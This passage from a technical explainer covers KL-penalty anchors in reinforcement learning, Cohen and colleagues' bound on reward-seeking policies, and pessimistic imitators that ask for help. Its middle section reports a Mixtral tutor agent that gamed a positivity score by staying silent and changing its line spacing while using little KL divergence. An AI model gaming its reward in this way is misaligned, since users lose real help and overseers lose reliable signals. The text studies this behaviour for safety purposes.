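5. A student that adopts this behaviour pays at most $k \ln 2$, or about $0.69k$ nats, however long it continues.

The published bound is looser than the proof supports because it divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying. If $k$ is 100, the student diverges from the clone by at most 69 nats, or 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 actions. The student can also imitate the clone until a suitable event occurs without adding to this divergence.

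As the record gets longer, more of the simplest events have already happened, so $k$ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and a small penalty exists. It does not show that training will find that policy or that high reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take the claim about harm from other work on imperfect rewards. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and the clones that Rudner and colleagues studied had the opposite fault of ruling out too much. The result is best read as a warning that better imitation, in the Bayesian sense, would not by itself make the penalty safe.

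### A tutor that learned to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a tutor in a written conversation. The unmodified model wrote the pupil's replies and also served as the anchor. A separate program scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent trained with PPO to maximise the total score over 256 tokens.

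*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup for training language models, in which the penalty has a fixed weight and is spread over the tokens, while the reward is given at the end. When Cohen and colleagues used a fixed weight, the agent either found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or was penalised so strongly that it never learned. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

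With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silent turns. After that, the model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very few. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with less success.

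Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's tutoring to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a student still behaves like its anchor.

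A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}$). Cohen and colleagues doubt that real tutors are silent even that often, and infer that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the model. This is plausible, but nobody could measure it, because Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, which may include broken transcripts, and not from a known group of trusted tutors. The experiment shows that a student can switch a predictive model into a simple, repetitive pattern with a small, one-off increase in KL divergence. It does not test whether reward-seeking behaviour requires little divergence because it is simple to describe, since silence would be simple whatever the reward.

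### Short lists of actions and long histories

The penalty for repeating an odd action is one-off only if the clone takes account of the history. A clone of a heater's controller that sees only the current state can't use the student's last action to raise the probability of repeating it. If that probability is 0.001 each time, repeating the action for all 144 decisions in a day brings a total penalty of 995 nats, or 99.5 units of reward with a weight of 0.1. The penalty therefore restrains the student much more here than in a conversation. It is weaker when one decision has lasting effects. A generator that has been switched off must stay off for several hours, so an action with a single penalty of 6.9 nats can lead to several hours of the wrong schedule.

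A short list of actions also reduces the problem that Rudner and colleagues found. With a softmax, the penalty for an action to which the clone gives a probability of one in a million is 13.8 nats, and it grows only logarithmically as the probability shrinks. If the imitation loss is a cross-entropy with the clone's probabilities as the target, its gradient with respect to each score never exceeds 1. The clone can still be falsely certain, though. If the loss of 15.7 for the driving clone trained on 10 minutes of data is a cross-entropy in nats, that clone typically gave the human driver's action a probability of about one in 6.6 million on unseen data.

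The penalty also depends on the choice of divergence. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse than KL. A limit of 0.01 would let the student give a probability of almost 0.01 to an action that even a perfect copy of the teacher rules out. The chi-squared penalty is 999 for the action that has a KL penalty of 6.9 nats. For the reward-seeking policy in the theorem, the same proof gives a chi-squared upper bound of $2^k - 1$, about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits, so it does not show that the policy's chi-squared penalty is small. A penalty this steep would also block good actions that the teacher rarely took.

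### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a pessimistic clone as the remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the clone asks the teacher what to do.

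Suppose three models remain plausible for the heater. They give the 50% level probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the 75% level the remaining probability in each case. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each level, 0.8 and 0.05, and asks for help the other 15% of the time. If the true teacher is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does. A KL penalty measured against the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured against the teacher. The action that had a probability of 0.001 now has a probability of zero, so any policy that might take it incurs an infinite penalty.

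This guarantee requires the models considered at the start to include the true teacher, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic when the teacher is human. It also depends on a threshold for which models count as plausible. The designers have to set this threshold well below the prior weight of the true model, and they can only estimate that weight.

In a toy simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left. It had a choice to make on only three steps in eight, and it asked for help on about 4% of those. The theorem on queries guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so queries become rarer. This is far less reassuring than the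 simulation, because if all models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on that sum is about $10^{50}$ for this example.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, when mistakes can be irreparable, any learner either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the learner acts alone when the state is close to ones it has already asked about, so a mentor still has to be available whenever conditions change.

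Nobody has yet built a practical version of the pessimistic imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible. The ensembles on the door task support that caution, because their uncertainty estimates stayed too low in some unfamiliar regions.

A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objects that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A strict anchor would rule out those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance. When the reward is a learned model, engineers can make that model pessimistic instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), students trained on a deliberately cautious reward model did better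 without a KL penalty than with one. This helps less with a hand-written reward that omits a requirement.

### Teachers that can answer and teachers that cannot

If the teacher can easily label any state, an engineer can often avoid both problems by applying the imitation loss directly to the teacher's labels, without a clone. The pessimistic imitator is better suited to teachers that can answer only some requests, such as slow optimisers and human operators. The system still needs a safe action to take while it waits for an answer. A delay of nearly a minute is acceptable when planning power stations for the next three days, but not when a car is approaching a junction.

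Cohen and colleagues would let a student that learns from a fixed set of recordings decline to act. A moving car cannot decline to act, because even stopping in traffic is an action, and one the recorded drivers may never have demonstrated. The engineer then has to specify a fallback by hand or collect more recordings in the states where the plausible models disagree.
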